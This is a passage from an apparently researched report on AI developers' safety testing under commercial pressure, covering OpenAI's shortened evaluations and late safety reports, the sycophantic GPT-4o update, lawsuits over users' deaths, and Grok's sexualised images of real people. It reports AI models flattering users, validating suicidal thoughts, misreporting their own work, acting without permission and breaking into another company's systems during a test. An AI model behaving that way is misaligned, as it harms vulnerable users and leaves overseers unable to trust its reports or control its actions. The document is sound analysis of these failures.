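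The most serious allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. McCauley made a similar accusation, which the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had also made in a memo to her and the other independent directors.

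These three accounts of one event may all come from a single witness. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever says that he got his information on this point, and the screenshots in that part of the memo, from Murati. He had not spoken to the lawyer concerned. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the board's review, and he realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman opposed a review. The testimony is therefore good evidence that senior people distrusted Altman on safety reviews, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without one.

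Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a law professor whom they paid $1,500 an hour. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reports that he assumed the facts as Musk's side described them. He said that on those facts a board could not accept a skipped review, even if the model later proved safe.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It deliberated for less than two hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI abandoned its mission, whether Altman misled Murati, or whether anyone skipped a review to release a product sooner. Miller's *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (2026) reports that several of OpenAI's witnesses disputed that it had given up its safety commitments, but the jury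 did not have to decide whether they or Musk's witnesses were right. Even a verdict on the merits would have revealed little about the quality of any safety test, because the claim was about a charity's purpose and the judge had made clear that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI.

### From six months to a few days

Later models' testing is compared with GPT-4's because OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before its public release in March 2023. The comparison makes GPT-4's testing look a little better than it was, because testing began around September 2022 and some of the Indian users may have been trying the model before it was finished.

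OpenAI released GPT-4o, which later figured in lawsuits over users' deaths, on 13 May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before safety testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper, whose article the Sun Journal carried. A member of the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks such as help with weapons, said the company had squeezed the tests into a single week to meet the launch date. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* quotes this person as saying that it was "just not the best way to do it" and that the team was rethinking its approach.

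OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly before release. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that the same team member agreed, saying that the company had met its obligations but admitting that the schedule was tight. The account is more credible because the person was defending the company on the main point.

GPT-4o's testing must have lasted longer than that week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside red-teamers who had access from early March to late June 2024. They started on unfinished versions of the model about ten weeks before the launch and continued for about six weeks after it. The week probably refers to the preparedness team's own tests.

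Those tests were supposed to decide whether the launch went ahead. Under the rules OpenAI published with the system card, it could deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI sent out party invitations before it had the results, so it appears to have expected the model to pass. That expectation may have been reasonable, because GPT-4o built on models OpenAI had already tested, and a party is easy to cancel. But a team that knows the launch date is fixed is less free to say it needs another month.

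In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing period again. Eight people familiar with the matter said the company had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI was about to release o3, a model built to reason through problems at length. One current tester called the shorter period "reckless" and said "we should be more cautious, not less", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

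The complaint was also about what the tests covered. To find out what a determined criminal could do with a model, testers can fine-tune it, which means giving it extra training in a dangerous subject such as the biology of viruses, and then test it again. This takes special data, computing power and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* points out that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models.

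Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, asked about the report, a spokesperson said it was not "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced. On the same day, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update overall but noticed that it no longer included a promise to test fine-tuned models, and accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

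### Safety reports that came late or not at all

A system card shows outsiders what a company tested, but it helps them decide whether to trust a product only if it is available when they start using it. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o on 8 August 2024, almost three months after the launch. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the safety report, in which it described the product as a frontier model. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it was "not a frontier model".

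That explanation may be correct, because "frontier" means the most capable models and OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 mainly as an improvement on GPT-4o in tasks such as coding. It also shows how much discretion companies have under the White House commitments, which promise a report for each significant new model but let the company decide which models are significant.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, when many people considered it the most capable model on the market. In mid-April, Obsolete noted that the model card was still missing and cited a Fortune article that concluded Google had broken its promises to the White House and at the Seoul AI summit. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model. It published a model card about three weeks after the release.

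In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. But the protest was also about whether the public could read the results in time. Calling the release experimental is also a weak defense, since the public could already use the model and was exposed to any faults it had. xAI went further that summer and released Grok 4 with no safety report.

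Publishing a safety report late is less serious than skipping a test, and Google may have finished all its tests on time and been slow to write them up. In that case, though, it already had the results at launch, and waiting for the report would have delayed the launch by about three weeks.

### What outside testers get in 2026

Third-party evaluators depend on developers for access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some of them now get days to study a model before release when they used to get weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer caps their usage. They reach the cap quickly and cannot run large tests in the time they have.

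Axios does not say which developers or models these testers meant, so nobody can check the claim against a particular release. It gives other reasons for the trouble besides haste. Bigger tests need more computing power, which has become expensive. Many models now score so highly on the usual cybersecurity tests that the scores no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and harder tests cost more to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, wanted to test whether models could exploit unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

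Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, attributes the short testing periods and limited access to developers letting testers in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. An evaluator that complains loudly about having four days may get no access next time. This also makes the public record unreliable, because testers have a reason to keep quiet about how little time they had.

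Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, thinks outsiders should examine models earlier than the period just before release, because a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests. His view gained some support the same month, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. If developers followed his advice, a short period before release would matter less, provided that outsiders had already examined the model.

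### Whether less time means less testing

OpenAI is right that automation shortens many tests, and a model that differs little from its predecessor needs fewer new tests. The periods that reporters compare may also not measure the same thing. The six months for GPT-4 covered a long stretch of work before release, whereas the "just days" for o3 may leave out tests on earlier versions.

OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models, known as checkpoints, and said they were nearly identical to the final models. A former technical employee called relying on checkpoints bad practice. Who is right depends on how much training OpenAI did after the tests, which outsiders cannot see.

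Developers do not normally publish how many hours they spend on safety testing, so nobody can add up the hours to determine whether tests have become shorter. Even the GPT-4o system card, which gives dates and the number of red-teamers, does not say how long each of them worked. For outside evaluators, hours would not be enough, because a week of unlimited use may be worth more than a month of shared, capped access.

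Automation does not explain everything that the testers described, however. Fine-tuning a model on dangerous material and having experts judge the result is slow, and faster question-and-answer tests do not replace it. OpenAI published no results from such work for its newer models and removed the promise, which makes it more likely that it was also testing less, not only testing faster. The testers who spoke to the Financial Times, some of whom presumably knew about the automated tests, also said that the work had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

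### Whether rivals set the dates

The evidence that testing time fell is stronger than the evidence of why it fell. No witness gave a rival's launch as the reason for the India test. Microsoft was far behind Google in search, and race models predict that the company behind will take more risk, but this only suggests a possible motive. Campbell's sworn testimony about a shift towards products belongs to the third grade of evidence. It supports commercial pressure in general but doesn't link any release date to a competitor.

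For GPT-4o, the preparedness team member's account is good second-grade evidence that a fixed launch date compressed the safety tests. OpenAI's reason for choosing that date is less clear. It presented the model one day before Google opened its annual developer conference, which looks deliberate, but that inference rests on timing alone.

The o3 report links shorter tests to competition most directly, because the Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with rivals. This too is second-grade evidence, since the sources were anonymous and the published summaries do not make clear how many of the eight gave this reason. The summaries also name different rivals, with Meta, Google and xAI in The Decoder and the Chinese company DeepSeek in the report on Investing.com. None connects the short tests with a particular launch. They describe a general hurry, which fits a race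 among many competitors better than a contest between two companies over one date. OpenAI has not said that competition shortened its tests, and gave efficiency as its explanation.

The only evidence linking Google's late model card to a rival is timing. The testers who spoke to Axios in 2026 complained of short testing periods but did not say that a competitor's launch had caused them.

The evidence about investors is even weaker. In April 2025, the same month as the report on o3, OpenAI announced that it had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, but the testers did not mention the money in their published complaints. Google, which could pay for its AI out of advertising profits, also published its safety report late, so the need to raise funds cannot be the whole explanation.

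## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

A year after GPT-4o's first release, OpenAI updated the model even though some of its own testers had doubts. It had run all its usual checks, whereas the dispute over the first release was about how long the tests took. The rollout finished on 25 April 2025, and within days users were posting examples of ChatGPT praising almost anything they typed. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

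Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells people what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, had a rule against this. As Fortune pointed out at the time, the document says that sycophancy "erodes trust" and that the assistant is there to be useful to people, not to praise them or always take their side. The White House commitments probably do not cover a routine update to an existing model, so the relevant promise for this release is the Model Spec.

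There are two detailed accounts of the decision. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) a week after the release. That November, The New York Times published Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval.

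### How user feedback became flattery

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI starts with a model trained on a huge amount of text. It trains this model further on examples of ideal answers, and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec and pleases users. The weight given to each signal determines what the model learns when the signals conflict.

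The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each answer. A hypothetical example shows how a modest change in the weight of this signal could change a model's behaviour. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.7 on the older signals combined and 0.4 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks have 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.64 to 0.58. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.62 to 0.61, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

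OpenAI has not published its real weights, but its explanation has the same form. The update also included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the employees who investigated the fault similarly concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

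OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A click records whether someone liked an answer at that moment, but it doesn't measure whether months of such answers are good for them.

### The testers who objected

OpenAI made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. It then A/B tested these, giving them to small groups of users and comparing the results. Users preferred the version staff called HH. Four employees told the Times that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

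Before the release, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by talking to it, which staff call a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over these impressions, and has since said that this was "the wrong call".

The two accounts agree on that much, but differ on three points.

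| Point | OpenAI's account | The New York Times's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers objected to | Some felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | The team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
| Why HH won | Users in the trial liked it | Users liked it and returned to it more often |
| What replaced HH | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | A version from March that was itself too flattering |

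The first point affects OpenAI's blame most, because it determines whether the company overruled people who had identified the problem, as the employees say, or only a vague unease, as OpenAI says. Three employees described the Slack channel, and OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague. Both accounts could be literally true, because a discussion on Slack may not count as a formal warning in a review.

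OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. Its release-blocking tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, although the company also checked answers about suicide and health. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, and staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but neither was part of the review. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, so the technique was available.

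Users' preferences also influenced the update twice, first in training through their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and then in the A/B tests that helped decide which version to release. A version that flattered people had an advantage at both stages, and the team that noticed the problem had no power to stop it.

### A rollback to another flattering version

OpenAI reacted quickly. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that HH was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

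The previous version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI therefore made GG the default again, and kept GPT-4o as the default model until August.

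The Times found nearly 50 people who had a mental-health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Its reporters describe cases throughout the spring and summer, but HH, the version that caused the scandal, was online for only a few days, so it can explain few of them. The number also doesn't show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without ChatGPT.

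### Error or pressure to grow

An honest mistake explains part of what happened. OpenAI ran its usual checks, the changes interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, and the company withdrew the update within days and published an unusually frank account of it. But its testers had warned that something was wrong, and several versions had done well in the tests, so OpenAI could have rejected HH without giving up the update. A mistake explains the return to GG even less well, because by then OpenAI knew about the problem and accepted some of it in exchange for better performance.

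OpenAI gave usage numbers so much weight because it was under pressure to grow. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot in early 2023, and that this was controversial at the time. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said the company looks at return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People do return because a chatbot is useful, but they also return because they have become dependent on it, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

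OpenAI had a reason to worry about this from a month-long study of 981 people, which it worked on with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the autumn of 2024. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used it more, but either way, usage was a poor measure of users' welfare.

Neither account says that a rival's launch influenced the April release. ChatGPT, with 500 million weekly users, was well ahead of its competitors, and race models predict that a company with a comfortable lead will be careful. A desire for growth fits the evidence better than a race does. Hill and Valentino-DeVries connect that desire to the billions of dollars OpenAI needed from investors, but they quote nobody saying that investors' expectations decided this release.

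### The fixes, and the users who did not want them

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its reviews and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that it detected mental-health problems better than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises. OpenAI added reminders to take breaks, started searching conversations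 for signs of self-harm, and introduced alerts for parents whose children seem to be planning to hurt themselves.

The company also published estimates of how many users might be in distress, based on a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release. About 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 560,000 and 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing such uncomfortable figures, but they do not show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed. They also do not show how much safer GPT-5 was, because there are no comparable figures for GPT-4o.

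Many users preferred GPT-4o to the safer GPT-5. OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but users complained so strongly that it soon restored the old model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Amanda Askell's argument that customers avoid products known to be dangerous does not work here, because the warmth these customers were paying for also made the model risky.

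OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. It cited declining use, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report gives another reason, which is that officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. Both reasons may be true, in which case OpenAI acted on the danger only when few customers were left to object to losing the model.

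### "Code Orange" and the plan for erotic chat

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He also said the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

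This message is the best evidence in the episode that competition affected OpenAI's thinking about safety. It belongs to the third grade, internal documents, although the public knows it only through employees' descriptions. The head of ChatGPT evidently saw the safer model's lack of appeal as a weakness against rivals. But the message does not show that OpenAI then made the model less safe, and in the same month the company released an update that it said was better at recognising distress.

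Altman announced a looser policy in mid-October. He said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again for those who wanted it. Users could now choose a personality, and verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations. In 2021 OpenAI had banned developers from using its models for adult content, after a dispute over Replika, an app whose users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI at the time, told the Times that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

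The only evidence linking competition to erotic chat is that Altman's announcement and Turley's message came in the same month. No published account says that one led to the other. Altman's stated reason was that the danger had diminished. GPT-5 gave him some grounds for saying so, but the company was still leaving the question of how erotica affects users to a newly formed council of outside experts.

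The pressure increased in December, when Altman declared a "code red" in response to Google. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red'* says Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to a reported 650 million in October. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed more subscription revenue to satisfy its investors. Altman told staff to pause side projects, including the video generator Sora, for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*).

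He also asked for "better use of user signals", according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had blamed a user signal for the sycophantic update. From this, Futurism predicted that the company would risk more sycophancy to increase engagement, though OpenAI now had tests that might catch the problem. Still, a market leader that relies more on what users like as its lead shrinks is behaving much as the race models predict.

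OpenAI had planned to launch erotic chat in the first quarter of 2026, but in March it put the plan on hold indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says staff worried about unhealthy attachment and about minors seeing sexual content. Investors thought the risks too great for a small commercial benefit. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects before deciding. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, also connects the hold with a shift towards business products.

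Thubron reports that OpenAI had by then dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed the plan. The company said it dismissed her because of a sex discrimination complaint against her and that her opposition had nothing to do with it. She denies the allegation. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

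So investors' money does not always weaken a company's precautions. Here investors helped stop a risky product, apparently because they expected it to earn little and bring trouble. They might have resisted less if they had expected a similarly risky product to earn much more.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour faced a harder test in September 2026, when the company was about to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the launch after tests showed that the model was less honest with users about what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

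As with HH, the model performed well and the objection was to its behaviour, but this time OpenAI acted on the objection. Staff had measured the fault in tests, while the doubts about HH had rested on testers' impressions, and OpenAI decided after a summer of public reports about AI systems misbehaving. Even so, the company kept its May 2025 promise while its rivals were still releasing models.

### The lawsuits over users' deaths

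Most of the lawsuits concern GPT-4o in general, not the April update. The parents of Adam Raine filed the first in August 2025, against OpenAI and Altman. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide on 11 April, two weeks before HH reached the public. According to the family's law firm, Edelson (2026), his parents allege that GPT-4o made him dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and gave him specific instructions and encouragement. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI rushed out a dangerous product "to try to win the AI race". He also said he expected to prove that the decision had added hundreds of billions of dollars to the company's value.

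OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had not caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued the chatbot had told the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family and offered instructions in its last messages. OpenAI has acknowledged, without accepting blame for this death, that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

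Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. The claim concerns the May 2024 launch, for which the preparedness team had a single week of testing. That team was looking for catastrophic risks, though, and nobody has shown that more time would have led it to test for flattery. In another case, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid belief that she was a threat to him.

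In February 2026 a judge grouped twelve cases into one proceeding in the San Francisco Superior Court and paused them until a coordinating judge was in place (*Order re Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Lawyers who advise AI companies point out, in Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, that such an order does not decide whether the claims have merit. A federal ruling in April that let a separate suit by the estate of Adams's son continue did not decide the merits either. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge decided only that the suit differed enough from the state case for both to go ahead.

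*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The states allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, and cite its models' sycophancy as evidence that it was manipulating users to increase engagement. Four more people or families sued in San Francisco on the same day. These are all allegations, and they are second-grade evidence of motive until the plaintiffs produce internal documents.

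Survivors and families of the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, make a different claim, that OpenAI knew from the killer's conversations that she was planning violence and failed to warn the police. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert them, and Altman has apologised. The company argues that the law should not hold it to a psychotherapist's duty to report threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

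One of the newer lawsuits bears on whether the fixes worked. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegation that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death, and that OpenAI alerted nobody. If they are right, the parental alerts OpenAI introduced in 2025 did not reach this family.

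The other suit concerns Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, who died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her medication in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports OpenAI's response that the model was older and no longer available, and that newer models are better at recognising emergencies. She died about a day before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which it had withdrawn six months earlier and then brought back because users complained.

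## Grok and the sexualised images of real people

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, started years behind OpenAI and Google, and the race models predict that such a company will take the most risk. Its chatbot, Grok, has its own app but also works inside X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022, when it was called Twitter. Anyone on X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply, so other people see its mistakes immediately.

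xAI signed the Seoul commitments, but pictures of people fall outside them. Its own rules are more relevant. Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, reports that xAI's acceptable use policy prohibits "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualisation or exploitation of children. These rules tell users what they may not do. They do not promise that Grok will refuse.

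### Antisemitic posts and Grok 4

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic claims in replies on X. xAI deleted posts and apologised, blaming a code change that had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. *Why regulation is essential to tame tech's rush for AI* (Khandhadai, 2025) also reports that the chatbot produced Islamophobic rhetoric. Khandhadai, who leads work on technology at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, blames such failures on companies doing too little to assess risks before release. She wants laws that make human rights due diligence compulsory, so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage to careless ones.

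xAI launched Grok 4, its most capable model until then, the day after the posts, without a system card. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called the way xAI had handled safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless. Both worked for competitors, and OpenAI and Google had also published safety reports late that year. But xAI gave outsiders nothing to check until August, when it published a model card. The missing report did not prove that xAI had skipped tests.

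xAI's small safety team makes thorough testing doubtful, though. In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report that the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as help with cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Devin Kim, a former engineer, is suing xAI over his dismissal in September 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he alleges that the company fired him for complaining that it neglected safety, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders.

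### How many pictures, and of whom

In December 2025 xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, so that a user could reply to somebody's photo with a short instruction and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. A report from The Independent on Newswav dates the feature to 29 December. Users had begun asking for such pictures a few days earlier, and Musk joined in by reposting images of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

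The detection company Copyleaks thinks performers in adult entertainment may have started the trend by asking for sexualised pictures of themselves as advertising. Gold reports that, almost at once, other users made the same requests about women who had apparently not consented. Some then asked for pictures of children. Researchers at AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that Grok complied with requests to put minors in erotic positions.

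Three groups counted Grok's sexualised images. AI Forensics examined a random selection of images. The New York Times published its own estimate in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample and scaled its results up to the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period.

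| Who counted | Period | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | More than 20,000 images | 53% of the images of people showed them in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women; 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| The New York Times | Nine days from late December | 4.4 million images | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
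| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sample of 20,000 images | About 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children |

The totals differ partly because The New York Times counted only women and estimated cautiously, while CCDH counted men, women and children. The larger figure is based on a sample of 20,000 images, of which 12,995 (65%) were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

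The figure for children is less certain. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 out of 4.6 million corresponds to about 100 images in its sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH judged every age correctly. CCDH used AI to help sort the images. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini to judge ages, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026), and AI Forensics' youngest group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. None of the three counts shows how many people had consented.

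Musk said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This could be true even if the estimates are right, because the estimates include images of people in underwear or bikinis. His statement does not address the complaint that Grok had sexualised children.

### Warnings and missing safeguards

xAI and X had months of warning. One person who worked on Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that users were often asking it to undress people from the spring of 2025, and that it complied about 90% of the time. In June a post on X about the problem received more than 27 million views. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, but they struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact.

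X's usual filter was also of little use. It detects child abuse images by matching uploads against a database of known illegal ones, which won't include a picture that Grok has just made. A system has to examine the new image itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that a developer can build a check that looks for a child in a picture and makes the AI more cautious. Such checks put a company at a disadvantage in competing for users because they slow the product down, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

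In November X laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on safety, according to The Information. Around December three senior people, including the head of product safety, left xAI's small safety team. A source told Gold that Musk had met staff in the preceding weeks and "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the dangers of their services every year, but X's three published reports never assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One of the reports classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X may argue that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle concludes that it is either part of X or closely enough related to belong in the reports.

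### A paywall before a block

On 1 January 2026 an xAI employee responded to a user's complaint by saying that the team was looking into tighter safeguards. The next day Grok's account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Grok generated this text in response to a user's prompt, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew or intended. Musk said on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X then said it was removing illegal material, suspending accounts and working with the police.

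The first publicly dated change to the product came on 9 January, when X limited the feature to paying users. Critics accused it of charging for abuse. The paywall shows that X could switch the feature off for most users and chose to keep it for the rest. On 14 January X added technical restrictions against undressing real people. It said it would block such pictures "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app.

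The block came 16 days after the date Newswav gives for the feature. OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering ChatGPT update much faster. The block also had gaps. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make the pictures in the Grok app. Reuters found that Grok produced sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

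Musk continued to put the responsibility on users. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that this is the company's first such case, and that xAI is also defending lawsuits in which the plaintiffs argue that the company is responsible. Under the United Nations standard, both the user and the company can be responsible.

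### The rights at stake

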